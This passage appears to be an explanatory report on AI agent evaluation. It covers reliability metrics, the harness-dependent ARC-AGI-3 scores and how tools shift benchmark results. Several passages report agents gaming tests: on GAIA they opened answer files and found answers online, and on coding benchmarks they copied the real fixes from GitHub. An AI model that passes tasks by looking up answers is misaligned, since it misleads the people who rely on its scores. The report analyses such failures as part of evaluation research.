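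METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work because they are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can usually score them. The people METR times lack background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. Both differences could make a horizon look longer than it would be in a real job.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be very wide in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's own researchers' use of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, which would put the 50% horizon for this work at roughly two or three hours. The 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes, going by the ratios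 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026).

Naam, who is critical of forecasts based on METR's chart, calculated that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He inferred those estimates from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, not from direct measurements by METR, which makes the comparison less certain. But the estimates could be off by a good deal and still be much longer than the companies' figures.

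Impossible tasks may explain some of the difference. Critics have objected that some of the tasks given to the agents may have been impossible, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to this. If no one can do 15% of the tasks, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. A company that measures its own agents would have the same problem, so it would need to know how often its staff complete the same tasks before blaming the agents for failures.

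## Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, though the difference in pace depends on the task and on how researchers define reliability. The most thorough comparison comes from Princeton University, where Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). The agents' accuracy (pass@1) rose steadily, while their overall reliability score rose only a little. That score averages very different measurements, some of which improved much more than others.

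### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues drew on industries where a failure can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and rail. Regulators there don't approve a system just because it works well on average. In aviation, for example, the target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Four concerns recur in the safety standards of these industries, and Rabanser and colleagues adopted them as the dimensions of reliability for AI agents.

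| Dimension | What it covers | How an expense-claims agent might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Doing the same thing when nothing has changed | It approves a claim on one run and rejects the identical claim on the next |
| Robustness | Coping with small changes in conditions | It fails because a receipt gives the date as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15" |
| Predictability | Recognizing when it is likely to be wrong | It reports 95% confidence in a wrong payment |
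| Safety | Keeping to the rules, and doing little harm when it breaks them | It pays a large claim without the manager's approval |

Safety has a narrow meaning here. It leaves out deliberate attacks on the agent and the question of whether the agent has acceptable goals.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues didn't try to estimate this probability for AI agents, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent will encounter, and researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure. So a reliability score of 0.87 in their study doesn't mean the agent works 87% of the time.

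### Scoring consistency, robustness and safety

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

If the agent always succeeds on a task, p = 1 and the task scores 1. The task scores 0.36 at p = 0.8 and 0 at p = 0.5. The hypothetical Agent A, which always gets the same 90% of claims right, scores 1. Agent B, which has a 90% chance of getting each claim right, scores 0.64 if the tester runs each claim enough times.

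A consistency score based on only a few runs is too high on average. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task and ran each one five times, some tasks would still produce four or five identical outcomes by luck, and its average score would be 0.2 instead of 0.

Outcome consistency is also 1 for a task that the agent fails every time. This is deliberate, because an office can plan around a failure that always happens, but it means the score is meaningful only alongside accuracy. By contrast, pass^k gives credit only for repeated success.

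Outcomes make up a third of the consistency score. Another third measures how similar the agent's actions are from run to run, both in how often it uses each type of action and in the order it takes them. The last third covers resources such as cost and time, and is calculated as e^(−v), where v is the typical spread between runs divided by the average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for resources on one benchmark, so its resource use on identical tasks typically varied by about half the average.

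Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio separately for faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions, then average the results.

The safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

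Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. For the safety score, a task's severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its worst violation. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 broke a rule 6.4% of the time on customer-service tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96.

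### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent can help its user by saying how confident it is in each piece of work. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. To score it, a tester groups the tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the gaps weighted by group size, and subtracts the result from 1.

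Discrimination is how well an agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Statisticians call this measure AUROC.

The Brier score combines the two. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then the version that Rabanser and colleagues use is

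Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

Suppose an agent files ten expense claims and gets eight right. Here are three ways it might report its confidence:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every claim | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 60% on the eight right claims, 40% on the two wrong ones | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 100% on every claim | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

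The agent in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk looking for the two bad claims would have to check all ten. The second agent's percentages are badly off, but the clerk could find both errors by checking only the claims below 50%. The two agents have the same Brier score, which is the only part of predictability included in the overall reliability score. It is therefore better to look at calibration and discrimination separately when choosing an agent.

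The third row shows that the Brier score also depends on accuracy. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its calibration score and Brier score both equal its accuracy. Both scores therefore rise when it gets more tasks right, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures.

### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026.

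Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed that setting. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, software either gave each tool call a 0.2 probability of a fault, such as a timeout or server error, or changed formats, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for broken rules.

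The fault test was milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time. The agent therefore sees an error on about 2% of its calls (10.5% of 20%).

The rewordings weren't always equivalent to the originals either. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a reworded version names Paris, which saves the agent a step.

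### Which scores improved

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results online. The table below uses its *Provider* page for Google to compare two pairs of models, about a year apart, and adds GPT-5.5 from April 2026. The last column is the robustness score for reworded instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Rewording |
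|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
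| τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales, so a rise of 32.5 percentage points in accuracy and 0.10 in reliability doesn't show that reliability improved more slowly. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap to a perfect score each new model closed. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash closed 61% of the gap in accuracy and about 38% in reliability, while the newer Pro model closed 50% and about 18%. The two measures improved by more similar amounts on τ-bench, where Flash closed 53% of the gap in accuracy and 50% in reliability, and Pro closed 37% and 26%. Small differences on τ-bench mean little, though, because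 each of its 26 tasks is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy.

Other companies' models fit the same pattern. Princeton researchers found that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because its set of tools is fixed, while agents on GAIA must use the open web, where many more things can go wrong.

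Averaged over the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. All four newer Google results in the table are at least 0.10 above the older ones, which is real progress for someone who cares only about getting the same result each time. Much of this gain doesn't show up in the overall consistency score, because that score also depends on whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order, and Google's newer models did so less often on GAIA. Agents in general were better at repeating the types of action they took than the order.

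Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Part of the explanation may also be that an agent that can't do most of the tasks will consistently fail them. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent with an accuracy of only 25.7% had an overall reliability score of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.5.

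Most agents coped well with faulty tools. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy, though probably partly because the test was mild. Rewording the questions reduced accuracy more. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy on GAIA, falling from 46.7% to about 32%, when the questions were made to look hastily typed. Newer models generally handled rewording better, but scores for this on GAIA still ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. A misread request can send an agent on an entirely different search on the open web, whereas on τ-bench it still leads to one of a few possible actions.

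Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. The best calibration score on GAIA was 0.97, from an agent with an accuracy of 68.5%, so its average confidence must have been close to its overall success rate. But some other models' gains seem to just reflect higher accuracy. On τ-bench, the calibration and Brier scores of both Flash models are almost identical to their accuracy, which is what an agent would get by claiming near-certainty every time. The Brier score accounts for more than half of the newer model's gain in overall reliability on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score depends on it.

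Discrimination didn't improve on GAIA, and in some recent models it got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57, against 0.77 for the older Flash model. The newer model gets far more questions right, but its stated confidence is much less useful for finding its wrong answers. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, though not in Google's models.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the share of tasks with a violation fell from 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all models, which matters to a company that wants an agent to pay expense claims.

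### Evidence from other researchers

Other researchers have tested parts of this framework on different tasks, and the clearest counter-evidence comes from *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026). It compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the root causes of faults, with three attempts per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. In this test, the stronger model mainly improved reliability, the opposite of what the Princeton results suggest. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one type of work, but Google's gains in outcome consistency point the same way.

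Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared agents' repeated runs with structured tools. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, averaging 0.87 out of 1, but the details they entered matched less well, at 0.69. Order was a bigger problem in the Princeton study, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended questions allow more routes to an answer. For expense claims, Yagubyan's result is more worrying, because an agent that always opens the right form can still enter a different amount each time.

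None of these tests shows whether an agent will behave the same way next week, after its provider has changed something. *GardenBench* (2026) proposes to check this by sending a model the same prompts at the same time each day, for under $50 per run.

### Objections and limits

Two equally accurate but imperfect agents can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do, so measuring accuracy doesn't replace separate tests of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such tests may be unnecessary for a perfect model, which would always be consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

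The consistency formula implies that a sufficiently accurate agent must also be consistent. If an agent's accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so measuring consistency separately would add little. At 80%, about the best accuracy in the Princeton study, the minimum is only 0.36.

Even 99% accuracy may not be enough if the remaining errors are unpredictable and expensive. In *New Paper*, an essay about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes job would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They note that a straight-line extension of the trend would reach 100% reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability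 to be as hard as the one before. The study's two years of data aren't enough to show which forecast is right, and the newest model it covers came out before GPT-6 Astra.

Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. Someone who asks for party ideas would be disappointed by the same list every time, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say users can drop or reweight any dimension that doesn't suit their purpose. This works for someone choosing a tool, but it weakens the claim that reliability as a whole has barely improved, because the size of the improvement depends on the weights. A user who ignored the order of an agent's actions would see more progress in the Google models than the published scores show.

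A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, made a related complaint about the first version. The reviewer said the study weights its metrics equally and gives little guidance on choosing other weights, although a bank would care much more about broken rules than about varying costs. The reviewer also asked whether some metrics overlap, which would make the overall score count the same strength twice.

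Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of the work agents do, and each agent ran in only one harness per benchmark, so a different harness could have produced different results. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be wrong. Setting the temperature to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

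They also corrected the consistency formula after the first preprint. The original overestimated the variation between runs, by a quarter for five runs, so any task with mixed outcomes scored below zero and the software raised the score to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 for that task instead of 0.36. Four readers noticed the mistake independently. Articles that quote outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75% are using the old formula.

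The final version also closed three loopholes in the GAIA tests. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the answer, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and find copies of the answers online. Princeton says the overall trend held after these changes.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, which helps explain why these assistants became popular despite their mistakes. Usually nobody checks a customer-service chatbot's answers before the customer sees them. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, contrary to the airline's policy, that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The customer bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused the refund. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, a Canadian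 tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages and rejected its argument that the customer should have checked the information elsewhere.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be useful for drafting expense claims but unacceptable for paying them. A clerk who reviews the drafts can catch the errors, but has to read every claim. If the agent pays claims directly, one in ten goes wrong, and the company finds out later or not at all.

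Some companies will want the agent to handle the claims it is confident about and send the rest to a clerk. This saves work only if the agent is less confident about the claims it gets wrong, which is what discrimination measures. With a score close to 0.5, like Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.52 on τ-bench, a clerk who checked the claims the agent was least confident about would find hardly more errors than one who checked claims at random.

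## Why did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores are both correct. They differ mainly because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested it on the same games in two harnesses that let it remember different things. Astra scored 62.7% in the harness where, after every move, it lost any reasoning it had not written down, and 99.9% in the one where it kept that reasoning.

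### The games and the scoring rule

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, explains that the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each game has several levels, starting with a tutorial that random moves sometimes solve. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

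Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize withholds from developers. ARC Prize made these games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level that the model finishes,

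level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among the people who finished that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. The harness stops a model that reaches five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 5 has five times the weight of level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a model that finishes four of the five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the average over all games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this rule penalizes every exploratory move but not thinking.

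A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games, because a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would get about the same score. A score of 100% is also well above the average for human testers, which OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs to be 48% on the public games.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the two settings

The best model scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and in May ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. OpenAI was puzzled that the score was still so low, because Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

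OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. Sol reasons privately before it replies, and ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after each action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

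OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one turn to the next. Compaction summarizes a history that has grown too long, whereas the old harness cut off the beginning. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. Because both settings were on, the 38.3% score doesn't show how much each one contributed.

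The 38.3% also isn't directly comparable with the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two. ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on the semi-private games, which are harder than the ones Sol played, and without the settings that OpenAI had switched on for Sol.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings if they were open to all API users and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3.

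A harness designed around the games can raise the score much further than general settings do. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema. It has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. The model underneath stays the same:

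| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Part of Schema's gain came from second attempts. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

### Astra's two results

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which it calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, and published both sets of results on 3 September. The adapter relies on memory features in the API of the provider, the company that supplies the model.

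Suppose Astra presses a key, sees a blue block slide two cells, and infers that the block probably opens the door of the same colour. In the Standard harness, Astra replies with its next action and any notes to keep. The harness makes the move and sends back the new picture with the notes. If Astra wrote down its guess about the door, it can use that guess in later moves. Otherwise, it has to work it out again.

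In the Provider Adapter, the harness also makes the move and sends back the new picture, but Astra's earlier reasoning stays available whether or not Astra wrote it down. ARC Prize calls this stored reasoning "opaque" because the tester can't read it. When the conversation gets too long, compaction shortens it, and Astra continues from the condensed version.

The harness wasn't the only difference between the two headline results. The 62.7% came from Astra's "max" reasoning effort and the 99.9% from "high", a lower setting. ARC Prize's results at the four highest effort levels, with costs rounded to the nearest $100, allow a fairer comparison:

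| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

At equal reasoning effort, the adapter's lead ranges from 36 points at max to 60 at medium. Reasoning effort therefore can't explain the gap between the headline scores. That gap would have been wider if ARC Prize had run both at high effort.

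Reasoning effort had a large effect on scores in the Standard harness but almost none in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". A likely explanation is that a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game on every turn, and extra effort helps it do that, while a model that keeps its reasoning has much less to reconstruct.

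Astra's runs cost less at higher effort, which is unusual. Astra needed fewer actions, so the harness called the model less often. The adapter runs were cheaper at every level in the table. TNW reports that in the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

There were 167 such cases, each a single game at a single effort level. With 55 games and six effort levels, ARC Prize would have had 330 combinations in all. The adapter runs must have finished nearly all of them to score so highly, so the Standard runs probably left about half unfinished. Astra's lower scores would then come largely from games it never completed, and less from wasted moves in games it won.

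Other work also suggests that memory is the main obstacle. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The winners of the paper prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

### Comparisons with the previous model

OpenAI's launch page put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news outlets, including TNW, repeated the comparison without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. OpenAI did estimate in a note that Sol would score about 30% in the newer set-up. The forum user intenex quoted this note in a complaint about the chart.

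The score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in the Standard harness, and from about 30% to 99.9% in the adapter. Astra is far better at these games than Sol in either harness, but the chart made the improvement look larger than it was.

### Figures that changed around the launch

OpenAI's draft announcement to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at max effort. The public version used the high-effort result instead, which TNW quotes as 99.99% and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists as 99.95%. Picking the best effort level added little more than a point here because every adapter score was already close to 100%. In the Standard harness, where scores varied much more, that choice could have added 24 points.

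OpenAI revised other figures after the launch. Fortune compared stored copies of the page and found five changes, which TNW describes. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench vulnerabilities rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The other two changes raised Anthropic's scores on a medical benchmark.

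Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, while a company is still settling the harness, grading and version of the model. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points for reasons like these. The revisions alone don't show which explanation is right, since some of them favoured a competitor. Chen suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published score.

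### GPT-6.2 Astra

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, also with the adapter. ARC Prize's list dates the result to 17 November 2026. The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that no model had reached 100% before, and that users were already complaining of faults in the new model. In the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which covers the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

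| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's list, which doesn't name the harness. The harness must be the adapter, because Fable's Standard score is lower.

The harness changes which model ranks first, with GPT-6.2 Astra leading in the adapter and Fable 5.2 leading by 11 points in the Standard harness. The adapter scores are saturated, while the Standard scores still span more than 30 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on its predecessor barely shows in the adapter but is 7.6 points in the Standard harness.

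### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. Every model would get the same short prompt and no tools, so that the score reflected the model and not the engineers' ingenuity. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The result supported the plan, because a high score with that harness was weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar task.

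A common harness also lets a reader compare models from different companies without knowing how each company's API works. If every provider chooses its own settings, one model may score higher because its company has a better memory system. Chollet acknowledged this as "a potential parity issue" but thought it acceptable as long as ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

### The case for the provider's own settings

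OpenAI argues that a generic harness can put a model in conditions it never meets in normal use. The company trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products run them that way. Removing that reasoning tests how well a model copes with an unusual kind of forgetting. The human testers also kept their memories between moves, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions behind the human baseline.

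The same harness also affects models differently. Gemini 4 Argon scores about 48 points lower in the Standard harness than in the adapter, while Fable 5.2 scores only about 16 points lower. Some of Fable's lead in the Standard harness may therefore come from taking better notes, which is useful but is a different skill from working out the rules of a game. In July there was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it had, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions even in the common harness.

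ARC Prize's concern about tailor-made harnesses applies much less to retained reasoning and compaction, because OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products and neither contains any information about the games. The benchmark's technical report had predicted that the most general harness ideas would end up in companies' APIs, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, an early technique for getting models to reason step by step.

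ARC Prize decided to publish and label both results for future models. But its summary list still mixes them, showing 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column. A reader who looked only there would make the same mistaken comparison as the news coverage.

### Which number a customer should use

The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing Astra with other models that have the same basic memory, while the 99.9% score better reflects what Astra can do on these games with its provider's memory features on. Developers outside OpenAI can use those features too. TNW notes that the adapter relies on documented parts of the API, and ARC Prize has published its testing code. ChatGPT already uses both settings.

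OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API over the older Chat Completions API, and says it has seen other testers get surprisingly low scores because a generic harness dropped the model's reasoning. A company that builds its own expense-claims agent could make the same mistake. The agent might work out on one screen that a receipt belongs to a certain trip, then have to work it out again on the next. Before concluding that the model isn't good enough, the company should check whether its software keeps the model's reasoning between steps.

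The difference would probably be smaller on short tasks. An agent that answers a single question has no earlier turns to forget, whereas success in an ARC-AGI-3 game depends heavily on what the player learned many moves ago. The 37-point gap is specific to these games, so it would be a mistake to add 37 points to a Standard-style score on another benchmark.

### Why saturation is no proof of general intelligence

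OpenAI's Greg Brockman ended a launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He presented this as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified as artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but did not describe Astra as AGI.

The reason is that ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it meets the efficiency standard on these games. But "any skill" covers far more than turn-based puzzles on a small grid with fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark, months before any model came close to saturating it, that saturation would not prove AGI.

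The technical report gives another reason for caution, which is that a company could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the successful solutions until the benchmark was no longer new to it. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes this strategy harder but can't rule it out. There is no direct evidence that Astra benefited from it.

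Gary Marcus, a long-time critic of AGI claims, was impressed by Astra's ability to build a compact symbolic model of each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the robustness of that ability the key question and expected many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world. A broader measure also supports some caution. Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, but TNW reports that at launch it only matched Sol, at 61, on Artificial Analysis' composite index of other tests. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether models can come up with genuinely new ideas, and hopes to launch it in early 2027.

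## How do tools, reasoning effort and computing infrastructure change scores?

Most parts of a protocol change a score by only a few points. Changes of ten or twenty points usually happen because a setting cuts the model off before it finishes or lets it look up the answer. ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depended heavily on memory, is an extreme case. On coding benchmarks, where researchers have compared harnesses most carefully, switching harnesses often changes the score no more than rerunning the same test.

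### Tools

A model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations in text, so a mathematics test with code execution mainly measures whether the model can set up the right calculation. A knowledge test with web search partly measures how well the model does research. Both skills are reasonable to measure if the model's users will have the same tools. But a web search can also find a copy of the test question with its answer.

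Agents often look up the answers on coding benchmarks, because the tasks come from public projects whose real fixes are on GitHub. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, first gave their agents web access, but discarded those runs after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix in 71% of attempts. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a leading model that copied fixes from GitHub word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds, so copying a fix doesn't prove that a model couldn't have written one. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, although the model would have failed some of them in an ordinary rerun too.

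Removing tools can also make almost no difference. Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 35 or 36 tasks with all its tools and stayed within one task of that with either removed. An agent without editing tools can still change a file by typing a command. Web access is different because it can supply information the model cannot get any other way.

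### Reasoning effort

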